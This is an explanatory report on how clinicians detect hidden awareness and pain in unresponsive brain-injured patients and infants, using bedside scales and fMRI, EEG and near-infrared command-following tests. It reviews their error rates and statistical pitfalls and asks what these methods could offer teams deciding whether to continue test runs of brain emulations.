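# Detecting hidden awareness and distress in patients and infants who cannot communicate, and what the methods offer for test runs of brain emulations

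## What has to be decided, and the terms needed

A brain emulation is a computer model meant to copy a particular brain's components and their causal interactions closely enough to reproduce the brain's function. The brain could be a mouse's or a human's, though nobody has yet faithfully emulated either. A test run is a run of an emulation before anyone has established its accuracy. The first runs of any emulation will be test runs, because its makers can check much of its accuracy only by running it.

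Suppose a team starts such a run and gets no intelligible output. The simulated body, if there is one, lies still or twitches. The activity inside the model also looks abnormal. Large populations of simulated neurons may be firing in synchrony, as neurons do during a seizure. The cause may be a wrong parameter in a model that feels nothing. Or the emulation may be aware, and confused, frightened or in pain, but unable to produce any output the team can interpret. Someone must decide whether to let it run. Stopping loses the data and, if the emulation is aware, ends an existence that a repair might have made bearable. Continuing could prolong any suffering.

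Doctors and nurses make a comparable judgement about patients who survive severe brain injury and do not respond, and about infants, who cannot say what they feel. Hawkins (2026), a specialist in palliative care for patients with severe brain injury, writes in *Can she hear me?* that families commonly ask her whether the patient can hear them, feels pain or is suffering. She finds these questions even more humbling than questions about recovery. Staff and relatives often have to act before anyone can answer them. *Updates in Management of Acute Disorders of Consciousness After Traumatic Injury* (Hudson, Seagreaves and Maiga, 2026) reports that they typically have to decide within seven to ten days of the injury whether to open the windpipe for longer-term breathing support, without knowing what state the patient will reach. A decision to withdraw treatment may not look wrong until years later.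 Giacino, Katz and colleagues (2018), in *Practice guideline update recommendations summary*, cite a follow-up of 108 people with traumatic brain injury, 17 of whom still could not follow commands a year after the injury. Eight of those 17 regained the ability over the next four years.

A patient differs from an emulation mainly in having a living human brain. We know from people who can report their awareness that such brains can support it, so the clinician has to find out whether this injured brain still does. An infant's brain is immature but of the same kind. With an emulation, the team does not know whether a running computer model can be aware at all, and a test cannot settle this if it was designed to pick out the aware members of a group already known to include some.

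### Wakefulness, awareness and the diagnoses

Wakefulness, which clinicians also call arousal, shows in open eyes and a cycle of sleeping and waking. Awareness is having some experience, of oneself or one's surroundings. The two usually occur together, but people have experiences while dreaming, and some brain-injured patients open their eyes but show no sign of experience.

A disorder of consciousness is a lasting state after brain injury in which awareness is absent or reduced. A patient in a coma is neither awake nor aware, and the eyes stay shut even under stimulation. *Resting-State Electroencephalography for Prognosis in Disorders of Consciousness Following Traumatic Brain Injury* defines coma as lasting at least an hour. *Disorders of Consciousness, Language and Communication Following Severe Brain Injury* puts the upper limit at about four weeks, unless drugs maintain the coma. In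 the vegetative state the eyes open and the patient sleeps and wakes, but every movement appears to be a reflex. In the minimally conscious state the patient gives slight or inconsistent but definite behavioural signs of awareness. Clinicians add "plus" if the patient follows commands or speaks intelligibly, and "minus" for simpler signs, such as following a moving object with the eyes. A patient who can reliably answer yes-or-no questions or use everyday objects has emerged from the minimally conscious state. Locked-in syndrome is not a disorder of consciousness, because locked-in patients are aware but almost completely paralysed. Giacino and colleagues include it among the conditions that examiners mistake for the vegetative state.

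The name "vegetative state" dates from 1972, and many clinicians dislike it. In *Unresponsive wakefulness syndrome*, Laureys, Celesia and colleagues (2010) proposed the alternative in their title, which is now common. They chose "unresponsive" over "unaware" because an examiner can observe that a patient fails to respond but can only infer that the patient is unaware. The inference is weak because, as *Questioning the dichotomy between vegetative state and minimally conscious state* points out, the diagnosis rests entirely on negative evidence. Laureys and colleagues give the example of Terry Wallis, whom doctors considered vegetative until he began to speak 19 years after a car accident. His records showed that he had become minimally conscious within the first year.

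### The Coma Recovery Scale-Revised

The usual instrument for telling these states apart is the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised, a bedside examination with 23 items on six subscales. On each subscale the lowest items are reflexes and the highest are behaviours that seem to need thought. The examiner applies sounds, objects, commands and painful pressure, scores the best response on each subscale, and adds up the scores for a total from 0 (worst) to 23 (best). The diagnosis depends on particular behaviours, at the thresholds below, rather than on the total.

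| Subscale (range) | Highest score compatible with the vegetative state | Scores that show at least a minimally conscious state | Scores that show emergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditory (0–4) | 2: turns toward a sound | 3–4: moves on command | – |
| Visual (0–5) | 1: startles at a visual threat | 2–5: fixates, follows, reaches for or recognises an object | – |
| Motor (0–6) | 2: pulls a limb away from a painful stimulus | 3–5: locates the painful stimulus, handles an object, makes an automatic gesture | 6: uses objects correctly |
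| Oromotor and verbal (0–3) | 2: makes sounds or mouth movements | 3: says intelligible words | – |
| Communication (0–2) | 0: none | 1: tries to answer, inaccurately | 2: answers accurately |
| Arousal (0–3) | 2: opens the eyes without stimulation | – | – |

One score in the third column is enough to rule out the vegetative state. A patient who shows only reflexes can score 9 points by getting the maximum in every row of the second column, while a patient with 7 points may be minimally conscious because some of those points came from following a mirror with the eyes. For this reason, according to *The influence of the CRS-R score on functional outcome*, clinicians should not base a diagnosis on the total score.

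*Diagnostic accuracy of the vegetative and minimally conscious state* (Schnakers, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues, 2009), a Belgian study of 103 patients, shows how much the scale adds to ordinary observation. The researchers first recorded the diagnosis that ward staff had agreed on from daily contact, then examined each patient once with the scale. Of the 44 patients the staff had unanimously judged to be vegetative, 18 (41%) met the criteria for the minimally conscious state. In 8 of the 18, the staff had missed a purposeful eye movement, which is easy to overlook without a set procedure, but 4 responded to spoken commands. The examiners knew the staff's diagnosis beforehand, which could have led them to see signs that weren't there. However, the scale counts a response to a command only if it appears on three of four trials.

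Giacino and colleagues put diagnostic error at around 40% across studies of this kind. They blame unstructured examinations, patients' deafness, paralysis and loss of language, and changes in responsiveness over time. A patient who does nothing in the afternoon may follow an object the next morning. They advise repeated standardised examinations. They also replaced the term "permanent vegetative state" with "chronic vegetative state", because too many patients had recovered after the date at which doctors used to declare the state permanent.

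Even a perfect examiner using this scale can detect only awareness that produces movement. *From detection to decision* (Wang, Xue and Di, 2026) points out that behavioural assessment evaluates whether a patient can express consciousness, and does not measure consciousness itself. Awareness that does not show in behaviour is called covert awareness, the term an international panel of specialists preferred among competing names in a poll by Schnakers, Overbeek and colleagues (*Consensus on covert awareness*, 2025). Some patients with no visible response to commands do respond to them on a brain recording, a finding called cognitive motor dissociation.

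This report refers often to two kinds of recording. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen across the brain, which follow changes in the activity of nearby neurons by a few seconds. It can locate a response to within millimetres but blurs its timing. Electroencephalography (EEG) uses electrodes on the scalp to measure tiny voltage changes from the summed currents of large groups of neurons. It tracks those changes by the millisecond but locates their source only roughly. Both methods measure physical quantities, so any conclusion about awareness has to be inferred.

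### Nociception, pain and distress

Nociception is the nervous system's processing of harmful stimuli. Pain is an unpleasant experience of the kind that injury usually causes. Nociception can occur without pain. For example, an anaesthetised patient's heart rate may jump at the surgeon's cut, and a leg can pull away from a pinprick even when a severed spinal cord stops the signal from reaching the brain. Pain can also occur without a harmful stimulus, as when an amputee's missing hand hurts. The coma scale reflects this distinction by treating pulling a limb away from painful pressure as compatible with the vegetative state, and reaching for the pressed spot as a sign of awareness.

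Specialists disagree about whether patients in a vegetative state can feel pain. Hawkins quotes an American task force of several medical societies, which in 1994 judged these patients "unaware and insensate". She contrasts this with the view of Panksepp and others that structures below the cortex contribute to feeling, so a patient whose cortex is inactive might still suffer. Patients in a vegetative state sometimes grimace and cry, which many clinicians regard as reflexes. Giacino and colleagues report that in some imaging studies the brain networks that support pain perception responded less in vegetative patients than in minimally conscious ones, but that in others the relation between level of consciousness and pain was unclear. They advise always assessing and treating pain, and being cautious about firm conclusions on suffering.

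Distress is any felt state that is bad for the one who has it, including pain, fear, confusion and despair. Hawkins argues that medicine concentrates on nociception and pain because they are easier to handle, and so neglects the distress of people who may be frightened or cut off but not in pain. This matters more for emulations, because a model that runs without a simulated body may receive no harmful stimuli. A test of its responses to such stimuli would then have nothing to measure, but the model could still be afraid or confused, if it can feel anything.

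### What a test result is worth

The performance of a test comes down to two numbers. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it detects. Its false-positive rate is the share of non-cases that it wrongly calls positive; specificity is one minus this rate. Neither number is what the person at the bedside wants to know, which is how likely this patient is to be aware given this result. That probability is the predictive value of the result, and it depends also on the prior probability, meaning how likely awareness was before the test. Bayes' rule connects them. With *p* for the prior probability, *s* for sensitivity and *f* for the false-positive rate:

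P(aware, given a positive result) = *s p* / (*s p* + *f* (1 − *p*))

In an example with figures invented for easy arithmetic, 200 of 1,000 unresponsive patients are aware, and a test has a sensitivity of 50% and a false-positive rate of 5%. The test detects 100 of the aware patients and misses the other 100. It also gives false alarms for 40 of the 800 patients who are not aware. So 140 patients test positive and 100 of them are aware, a predictive value of 71%. Of the 860 who test negative, 100 are aware, or about 12%. A negative result therefore lowers the probability of awareness from 20% to about 12%, which is far from ruling it out.

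What a positive result means also depends on the prior, even when the test stays the same. If only 20 of the 1,000 are aware, the test finds 10 of them and gives 49 false alarms, so a positive result means awareness only 17% of the time. If 500 are aware, the figure is 91%. With patients, researchers can at least argue about the prior using data on similar patients. With an emulation, one member of the team may think it 2% likely to be aware and another 50%, for philosophical reasons that no recording will change. They could agree on everything about the test and still, after the same positive result, put the probability of awareness at 17% and 91%. They would also be assuming that a sensitivity and a false-positive rate measured in human brains hold for an emulation, which nobody has checked.

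### No independent standard

Researchers measure a test's sensitivity in people known to be aware and its false-positive rate in people known not to be, so they need some way other than the test to establish who is aware. Many medical tests can be checked independently; for example, a pathologist can examine the tissue after a scan suggests a tumour. For awareness, the only independent evidence is people's reports and behaviour, and the test is needed for brain-injured patients who provide neither.

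The difficulty already affects the bedside scale. Schnakers and colleagues acknowledge in the Belgian study that a critic could take the staff's diagnosis as the standard, which would make the 18 patients false positives by the scale rather than misses by the staff. The numbers fit either reading, so the case for the scale rests on a judgement about the patients' behaviour. Reflexes alone can hardly explain a patient who moves as told on three of four trials. This is a good argument, but it still relies on behaviour, so it does not help with a patient who never moves. If behaviour is the standard, every case of covert awareness detected by a scanner counts as a false positive.

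Anaesthesia studies cannot conclusively show whether a test detects awareness, even though researchers can switch responsiveness off and on in healthy volunteers and question them afterwards. Anaesthetics impair memory, so a volunteer who remembers nothing may have been aware and forgotten it. The same doubt applies to patients who recover but don't remember the time when they were unresponsive. *Brain imaging reveals covert consciousness during behavioral unresponsiveness induced by propofol* acknowledges that neither kind of research can truly validate a test for consciousness. It relies instead on agreement with other evidence, so that a test becomes more credible as its results match those of independent methods.

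That kind of support starts with people whose awareness nobody doubts. Researchers try a measure first on healthy volunteers who can describe their experience, then on patients who respond a little, and finally on patients who do not respond at all. At each step they rely on the similarity between human brains. No emulation yet exists whose reports of experience could serve as that starting point, so a team that applies such a measure to a test run has to carry it over from human brains in a single step.

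## How a command-following test with fMRI or EEG is run

A command-following test with fMRI or EEG checks whether a patient follows instructions, as the bedside examination does, but the patient doesn't have to move. At the bedside, the examiner asks the patient to squeeze a hand and watches for the squeeze. In the fMRI or EEG test, the researcher asks the patient to imagine or attempt a movement and looks for the change in brain activity that healthy people show when they follow the same instruction.

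*Detecting awareness in the vegetative state* (Owen, Coleman and colleagues, 2006) made the method widely known with a single patient, a 23-year-old woman still in a vegetative state five months after a severe head injury. The researchers put her in an fMRI scanner and told her to imagine playing tennis at some points and walking through her home at others. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury*, a 2024 review, describes her brain activity as similar to that of healthy volunteers given the same tasks. Later tests use other equipment and tasks, but most follow the same steps.

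### Choosing the task

The task must be simple enough to explain in a sentence and must change the activity of a brain region that the equipment can measure. Imagining tennis does this in the supplementary motor area, a region on the inner surface of the frontal lobes that helps to plan movements. Imagining a walk around the house does it in the parahippocampal gyrus, a region on the underside of the brain that becomes active when people find their way through real or imagined places. Researchers use two tasks to check that the patient's brain isn't just becoming more active whenever somebody speaks, which would produce the same response to both instructions. A patient who follows the instructions should show one pattern for tennis and another for the house.

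Scalp electrodes pick up little from a region as deep as the parahippocampal gyrus, so EEG tests mostly use hand or foot movements. When people move a hand, or imagine moving it, certain brain rhythms weaken over the part of the motor cortex that controls that hand. In *Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State*, Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2012) asked a patient who had been repeatedly diagnosed as vegetative over 12 years to try to move each hand rather than imagine moving it. They found evidence of attempted movement using only four electrodes. Trying to move is probably easier than imagining a movement, but it may tense the muscles, which produce larger voltages at the scalp than the brain does.

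### Alternating task and rest

The patient performs the task in blocks, with rest in between. The University of Cambridge, which took part in the largest study so far, describes 15 to 30 seconds of repeated imagery separated by equal periods of rest. The rest periods give a baseline from the same patient within the same few minutes. They have to alternate with the task because the scanner's signal and the patient's wakefulness both drift. If all the rest came before the imagery, this drift could be mistaken for a response.

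The patient has to sustain the task for two reasons, and the first is technical. The fMRI signal lags behind neural activity, and its response to a task is small compared with the noise. A long block gives the response time to build up, and repeating the block lets researchers reduce the noise by averaging. If the noise is independent between blocks, averaging *n* blocks divides it by the square root of *n*, so eight blocks cut it to about 35% of its level in one block.

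The other reason is that a sustained response is harder to explain without awareness. A familiar word can trigger a brief brain response in someone who isn't paying attention to it. But a person has to understand an instruction, remember it and hold attention on it to keep imagining tennis for half a minute, stop when told, and start again on the next cue. Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, argue that a task that requires all of this over minutes keeps false positives rare. They accept that this also makes the test harder than the bedside examination, so some aware patients will fail it.

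### From the recording to a result

An fMRI recording divides the brain into tens of thousands of small cubes called voxels, each a few millimetres across, and gives a signal over time for each one. Before looking at the patient's data, the researchers draw the curve that an obedient brain should produce. It is high during task blocks and low during rest, with a delay and some smoothing to allow for the slow blood response. For each voxel, software then finds the number *b* that best fits the equation

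signal(*t*) = *b* × expected curve(*t*) + baseline + noise

If the voxel's activity is unrelated to the instructions, *b* should be close to zero. The software divides *b* by its standard error, which measures how far noise alone would typically shift it, to get a test statistic. It then calculates how often noise would produce a statistic at least as large.

Testing so many voxels at once produces false positives. At the customary threshold of 5%, a scan of 50,000 voxels from a patient who did nothing would show about 2,500 "active" voxels by chance. Researchers therefore correct for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here would lower it to one in a million. This is stricter than necessary, because signals in neighbouring voxels tend to rise and fall together. A common alternative, cluster correction, counts only groups of adjoining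 active voxels larger than noise would be expected to produce.

Researchers can also test fewer voxels. If they expect imagining tennis to activate the supplementary motor area, they can search only, say, 200 voxels there, and the simple correction then requires a result that noise produces once in 4,000 times. They have to choose the region before seeing the data, because picking whichever region looks active amounts to searching the whole brain while correcting for only a small part of it. But in these patients, an injury can distort the brain or destroy the chosen region, so the search may miss a real response.

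EEG analysis starts from the strength of the signal in each frequency band at each electrode. Some teams compare these values between task and rest, one electrode at a time, and correct for the number of comparisons. Others use a classifier, a program that sorts short segments of the recording into "task" and "rest". They train it on some segments and test it on others. If it does no better than chance, the test has not detected a response. A classifier that was only guessing would get 60 or more of 100 independent segments right about 3% of the time. But neighbouring segments of EEG are often not independent, which makes such lucky results more common than calculated. Many teams instead shuffle the labels hundreds of times, rerun the analysis after each shuffle, and check whether the real labels gave a better result than nearly all the shuffled ones.

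The last step is to apply a rule for deciding whether the patient is positive. Bodien and colleagues used a broad rule because they combined results from six centres, each with its own procedures. They classed a patient as having cognitive motor dissociation if the patient showed no command-following or intelligible speech on the Coma Recovery Scale-Revised but had a positive result on at least one fMRI or EEG task. Software made the decision at each centre, so that nobody's hopes could affect a borderline case. Accepting any one positive result finds more aware patients but also produces more false positives. Two independent tests with a false-positive rate of 5% each would together give a false positive in nearly 10% of unaware patients.

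### Testing healthy volunteers first

When a patient's recording shows no response, the patient may be unaware, or the task and analysis may not work on anybody. Researchers can rule out the second explanation only by testing people who certainly understood the instruction and can confirm afterwards that they followed it. Bodien and colleagues report that their centres had tried their methods on groups of 5 to 16 healthy people and detected a response in 70% to 100% of them, so the lack of a detected response cannot show that a patient is unaware.

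Researchers can also use the volunteers' data to settle the analysis before they see any patient data. Every analysis involves choices, such as which frequencies to filter out, and a team that tried many combinations on a patient's recording would eventually find one that gave a positive result. Choosing the settings on the volunteers' data avoids this, but it makes the volunteers' own results look better than they should, because the settings were picked to suit them.

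### Could the words alone produce the activity?

Nachev and Husain, and separately Greenberg, objected that the words "tennis" and "house" in the 2006 study might have triggered the activity automatically in a patient who was not aware. Owen, Coleman and colleagues (2007) replied in *Response to Comments on "Detecting Awareness in the Vegetative State"* that automatic responses to words typically last a few seconds, while the patient's activity lasted the full 30 seconds of each task, until she heard the cue to rest. They added that automatic responses occur in regions that process words, while hers appeared in the regions that healthy people use for the two kinds of imagery.

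Their third answer was an experiment Greenberg had suggested. They scanned a healthy volunteer who heard sentences such as "The man played tennis" but was not told to imagine anything. Using the same analysis as for the patient, they found no sustained activity in any of the regions in question.

The duration of the response is the strongest of these points. The experiment had only one subject, with an uninjured brain, and a damaged brain might handle words differently. Nachev and Husain also argued more generally that brain activity is not sufficient evidence of a behaviour unless someone has shown that the activity cannot occur without that behaviour. Owen and colleagues replied that no finite number of experiments could show this. That seems right, and the same standard would disqualify the bedside examination, since nobody has proved that an unaware patient could never squeeze a hand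 on command. An objector could still suppose that an injured brain carries out a spoken instruction for 30 seconds without any experience. Neither a recording of a response to commands nor a hand squeeze can exclude that.

### Turning imagery into answers

*Willful modulation of brain activity in disorders of consciousness* (Monti, Vanhaudenhuyse and colleagues, 2010) later addressed the objection about trigger words more directly. The researchers gave the tennis and navigation tasks to 54 patients in Cambridge and Liège, 23 diagnosed as vegetative and 31 as minimally conscious. Five patients, four of them from the vegetative group, produced the expected activity, and all five had traumatic injuries. When the researchers examined these five again at the bedside, more thoroughly, they found some sign of awareness in three and none in the other two.

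The researchers then used the imagery to get answers to yes-or-no questions. They first recorded the pattern of brain activity for each task separately. They then told the person to imagine tennis for "yes" and walking through familiar places for "no", or the reverse, and asked a factual question about the person's life. The cue to respond was the word "answer", repeated after each rest period. They decoded the reply by checking which recorded pattern the new activity resembled more. This gave the correct answer every time in 16 healthy volunteers, who each answered three questions.

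The researchers tried it with one of the five patients, a young man who had arrived with a diagnosis of vegetative state. His brain activity matched the right answer to five of six questions, such as whether his father had a particular name. Neither region responded for the sixth. Someone guessing would get five out of five right about 3% of the time. Nobody managed to communicate with him at the bedside.

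Because the cue was the same whichever answer he gave, its sound could not have determined which region became active. He had to combine the code, the question and his own memory. This makes his awareness much harder to doubt than that of a patient who only passes the imagery test, although the evidence comes from one person. Since "no" has its own task, researchers treat a lack of activity as a missing answer and don't mistake sleep or a lapse of attention for a reply. Once a patient has answered questions that the family can check, researchers can ask about things only the patient knows, such as whether he is in pain. But each question takes several minutes of scanning and yields at most one "yes" or "no".

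### EEG at the bedside

Few patients can travel to a scanner repeatedly, so researchers adapted the test to EEG. In *Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state*, Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2011) asked patients to imagine squeezing their right hand or moving their toes each time they heard a tone. A classifier could tell the two kinds of imagery apart in 3 of 16 patients diagnosed as vegetative and in 9 of 12 healthy volunteers. Other researchers later reanalysed the patients' recordings and disputed the result.

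Most of the patients in these studies had been injured months or years earlier. Claassen, Doyle and colleagues (2019), in *Detection of brain activation in unresponsive patients with acute brain injury*, instead tested people in intensive care, where families and doctors make many of the decisions about life support. They took consecutive patients from a single unit, so they could not pick promising cases. According to NEJM Journal Watch, one command was to keep opening and closing a hand, and the other was to stop. The two commands had almost the same wording, so their sound explains less of any difference between the recordings. A classifier found a response in 16 of 104 patients (15%).

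According to Columbia University Irving Medical Center, where Claassen works, staff running such a test in intensive care must synchronise the spoken commands closely with the EEG recording, examine the patient at least once or twice a day because consciousness fluctuates, and provide extra computers for the analysis. Claassen also warns that a poor design or a wrongly applied analysis can lead researchers to mistake artifacts for brain activation.

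### How many patients respond

Earlier studies were mostly small and came from single centres. Bodien and colleagues pooled data that six centres in Europe and North America had collected between 2006 and 2023. They excluded 125 of the 478 patients, mostly because a bedside score or the brain recording was missing. The remaining 353 adults had a bedside score from within seven days of the recording, and the bedside examiners did not know the results of the brain tests. Half had traumatic injuries, and the median time since injury was about eight months. At the bedside, 241 of the 353 showed no response to commands, but 60 of these (25%) responded on fMRI, EEG or both.

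The 25% covers all 241 patients, but 101 of them were in a minimally conscious state "minus", so examiners had already seen signs of awareness in them. Of these, 32 (32%) responded, compared with 28 (20%) of the 140 in a coma or vegetative state. The 20% is the relevant figure when asking whether a patient who seems unaware is in fact aware, though people often use the 25%. Hawkins, for instance, applies it to patients with a diagnosis of unresponsive wakefulness syndrome.

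The rate also depended on the type of injury, at 36% after traumatic injury and 9% after cardiac arrest, which deprives the whole brain of oxygen. Of the patients tested with both fMRI and EEG, 36 of 79 responded, compared with 11 of 61 tested with fMRI alone and 13 of 101 tested with EEG alone. Part of that gap presumably comes from having two chances to respond, and part may come from differences in which patients got both tests and where they were tested.

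Neither 20% nor 25% is a reliable estimate for all such patients. The rate at individual centres ranged from 2% to 45%, and the centres used different tasks, analyses and ways of recruiting. Many of the long-term patients joined because relatives heard about the research, according to Mass General Brigham's *International Study Detects Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*. All of the long-term patients had also survived long enough to take part. The study is not an independent check on earlier ones, since 232 of its 353 patients had appeared in previous publications.

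### Near-infrared spectroscopy

Functional near-infrared spectroscopy, a newer method, measures blood oxygen as fMRI does, but with light. Sources in a cap shine light through the skull, and detectors a few centimetres away measure how much returns. Blood absorbs the light differently depending on how much oxygen it carries, so the detectors register changes in blood oxygen in the outer layer of the brain.

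*Near-Infrared Spectroscopy to Assess Covert Volitional Brain Activity in Intensive Care* (Zarifkar, Kolisnyk and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of 50 patients in Copenhagen. The team told the patients to stick out their tongues, a movement that is easy to understand and has its own area of motor cortex. Each recording lasted about 12 minutes and had three series of eight repetitions, each with 15 seconds of tongue movement and 15 of rest. The recordings of 14 patients were too poor to use. Among the other 36 patients, 23 were in a coma or vegetative state, and 8 of those 23 (35%) showed activation. Activation also appeared in 18 of 19 healthy volunteers, although the team had chosen the analysis settings that gave responses in the most volunteers.

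The 35% figure comes from few patients, and the active spots varied between them, which makes it harder to predict what a genuine response should look like. Zarifkar and colleagues consider their finding preliminary, so they call it "volitional brain activation" rather than "covert consciousness". They also tried reading the results by eye during the test, but this missed half of the responses that the later computer analysis found. The method is quick to set up, but so far it does not give dependable results during the test.

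### Cost, access and demands on the patient

The methods differ mainly in where staff can use them and in what spoils a recording.

| | fMRI | EEG | Near-infrared spectroscopy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Scanner room | Bedside | Bedside |
| Cost | High | Low for the equipment, but the analysis needs specialists | Lower than fMRI |
| What prevents or spoils a recording | Metal implants, inability to lie flat, movement | Muscle activity, electrical noise | Hair colour, room light, blood flow in the scalp |
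| Where it can detect activity | Surface and deep regions, precisely | Mostly near the surface, roughly | Near the surface only, roughly |

Moving a patient on a ventilator to a scanner is difficult and carries some risk, so staff usually run an fMRI test only once. They can repeat an EEG the next day, which matters because patients' responsiveness fluctuates. Few patients get either test. Bodien and colleagues write that only a few academic centres in the world have the staff and equipment. European and American guidelines support using the tests to look for cognitive motor dissociation, while the British one recommends further research before they enter routine care.

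With any of these methods, the patient must hear the instruction, understand it, remember it, and keep up the effort through many repetitions. Attempting to move a hand or the tongue probably takes less concentration than imagining a tour of one's home, but it still takes a good deal. *Low-level language processing in brain-injured patients* notes that EEG imagery tests remove the need to move but still require sustained attention. Aware patients will fail all of these tests if they are deaf, have lost the ability to understand speech through their injury, are too drowsy or in too much pain to concentrate, or do not want to cooperate. Infants cannot take these tests, and an emulation of a mouse could not either.

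## How often command-following tests are wrong

A command-following test can miss a patient who is following the instructions or report a response in one who is not. Misses are easier to count because researchers can test patients who visibly follow commands at the bedside. There is no group of patients who are certainly unaware, so most teams have calculated how often chance should produce a positive result, and some of those calculations were badly wrong.

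### Misses

Besides the 241 patients who showed no response to commands at the bedside, Bodien and colleagues tested 112 who visibly followed commands or spoke intelligibly. fMRI or EEG detected a response in 43 of these 112 (38%) and missed the other 69 (62%), including 18 of the 35 patients who had emerged from the minimally conscious state.

When patients were tested with both EEG and fMRI, 25 of 43 (58%) responded, compared with 8 of 37 (22%) with EEG alone and 10 of 32 (31%) with fMRI alone. The centres had detected responses in 70% to 100% of healthy volunteers, so tasks or software that fail on uninjured people could explain at most about half of the misses.

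Bodien and colleagues suggest several other causes. One is that the tasks probably require greater concentration, although they concede that nobody has proved this. Their centres also chose strict analyses to keep false alarms rare, which made the tests less sensitive. Finally, patients' condition fluctuates, and about 30% of the bedside examinations took place more than a day before or after the recording.

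fMRI and EEG also seldom picked out the same patients. Raw agreement is a poor measure of this, because two unrelated tests that each call 30% of patients positive will agree on 58% of them by luck. Researchers therefore use kappa, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was only 0.02 to 0.04 between fMRI and EEG, and 0.09 to 0.15 between the bedside scale and either method. Low sensitivity alone would produce a low kappa. If half of a group is aware, and two tests each detect 30% of the aware patients, independently, with a false-positive rate of 5%, their kappa would be about 0.11. The observed kappa between fMRI and EEG is even lower, which Bodien and colleagues think may reflect fluctuating awareness or a difference in what the two methods measure.

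The share of patients with no visible response who tested positive ranged from 2% to 45% across centres. Differences in sensitivity may also explain part of this range, but the study cannot separate their effect from that of differences between the patients.

Bardin, Fins and colleagues (2011), in *Dissociations between behavioural and functional magnetic resonance imaging-based evaluations of cognitive function*, studied seven patients with severe brain injuries and 14 controls. According to Hawkins, three patients failed the imagery test, but one of them later emerged from the minimally conscious state and reported that she had understood the task and tried to do it. This is one patient's recollection, but it is independent evidence that the test missed her awareness, which researchers in this field almost never get.

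Hawkins also counts the 2010 study with the tennis and navigation tasks as evidence of misses. Only 1 of its 31 minimally conscious patients produced the expected activity. This evidence is weaker, because patients can be diagnosed as minimally conscious just for following an object with their eyes, so some of the other 30 may have been aware but unable to follow any instruction.

The 38% may not apply to patients with covert awareness. If their injury has mainly cut the pathways for movement, they may concentrate better than a typical patient who can squeeze a hand, and the test would detect more of them. If their injury is simply more severe, the test would detect fewer.

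### Treating related trials as independent

The best-known dispute over false alarms concerns the 2011 EEG study by Cruse and his co-workers, which reported responses in 3 of 16 patients diagnosed as vegetative. They gave their data and software to Goldfine, Bardin and colleagues, who concluded in *Reanalysis of "Bedside detection of awareness in the vegetative state"* (2013) that the recordings held no statistical evidence of a response.

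Each block in that study began with the instruction for the hand or the toe task, followed by 15 tones that each marked one trial. The classifier sorted the trials using 30,000 measurements from each trial. The team judged whether it did better than chance using the binomial distribution, which treats each trial as a separate coin toss.

However, trials from the same block can resemble one another for reasons unrelated to the instruction. The patients' recordings contained a lot of muscle activity, which rose and fell from block to block. If a patient's jaw is tense throughout one toe block, that tension will make all 15 trials in it look alike. The web appendix to the reanalysis illustrates the consequence with coin tosses. In 100 tosses of a fair coin, fewer than 40 or more than 60 heads come up only about 3.5% of the time. If the coin is tossed only 10 times and each toss is recorded as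 10 tosses, the share of heads falls outside the same limits about 34% of the time. A calculation that assumes 100 independent tosses would then make an ordinary result look remarkable.

Goldfine and colleagues found two signs that this had happened. In the patients, the EEG differed between blocks of the same task by more than measurement error could explain. The classifier also scored far below chance too often, consistently confusing hand trials with toe trials at some time points. Following instructions would not cause this, but correlated trials would, because they make extreme results more common in both directions.

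Goldfine and colleagues also found that Cruse's team had always tested the classifier on a hand block and a toe block that were next to each other. When they tested it on blocks further apart, its accuracy fell to chance in one of the three positive patients and below chance in another. This suggests that the classifier had learned something that drifted slowly through the session. One of the three healthy volunteers with positive results showed a similar drop, so the problem was not confined to patients.

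For their own test, they shuffled the labels of whole blocks instead of single trials. Only one of the three patients still had a p-value below 5% (2.9%). With 16 patients and a 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about one such result, and no patient's result was significant after correction for the number of patients. Two healthy volunteers stayed positive. A simpler comparison of task with rest showed the usual weakening of rhythms over the motor cortex in the volunteers and no significant change in any patient.

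The three patients may still have been responding. The patient with the 2.9% result had completed only four pairs of blocks, which can be relabelled in just 35 ways, so the smallest possible p-value was 1 in 35, or 2.9%. If nobody else in the group responded, the corrected threshold was about 0.3%, so this patient could have followed every instruction perfectly and still failed the test. Goldfine and colleagues say that they were testing whether the evidence for a response was convincing, and that it is unclear whether anyone could show that a patient did not respond.

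Cruse, Chennu and colleagues (2013) replied in the same issue of *The Lancet*. Two months earlier, Cruse and colleagues had published their four-electrode test of attempted hand movements, which uses permutation instead of the binomial calculation to assess significance. This method is better, but they used it on another patient, so it cannot show whether the first three patients responded.

### Recordings without commands

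Researchers can use a no-command control to measure false alarms without knowing which patients are aware. They take a recording made while nobody gave commands, mark the times when commands would have come, and run the full analysis. Because there were no commands to follow, every positive result is false, even if the patient was aware.

In a November 2026 preprint, *False-Positive Calls of Reimplemented Published Analyses for Covert Command-Following*, Gorenshtein, Adiniaev and colleagues applied this check to ten published EEG analyses, which they rebuilt from the original papers and, where available, public code. They ran the analyses on existing recordings from 974 people who had had an EEG for ordinary clinical reasons. They then fixed all their rules and repeated the test on 730 new patients. They also used recordings from 544 comatose patients about 24 hours after cardiac arrest.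 Three of the ten analyses had false-alarm rates far above 5%.

| Analysis | Clinical EEG, first patients | Clinical EEG, new patients | Coma after cardiac arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfine 2011 | 23.3% | 22.9% | 11.5% |
| du Bois 2026 | 22.2% | 24.8% | 27.3% |
| Guger 2018 | 13.8% | 12.5% | 14.0% |
| The other seven | 0.0–6.9% | 0.0–5.2% | 0.0–2.7% (three analyses) |

The 2011 method by Goldfine, who was also first author of the reanalysis, had the highest rate among the first patients. The du Bois analysis classified as positive 29 of 83 patients whose EEG after cardiac arrest showed a suppressed background, a sign of very little activity in the cortex.

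The results for the other seven are more reassuring, and two of them bear on often-cited studies. Claassen's 2019 classifier, run with the original code, gave false alarms in 6.9% of the first patients and 3.4% of the new ones. The original study had found responses in 16 of 104 patients in intensive care. At these rates, chance would produce about four to seven positives among 104 patients, which could account for a fair number of the 16 but probably not all.

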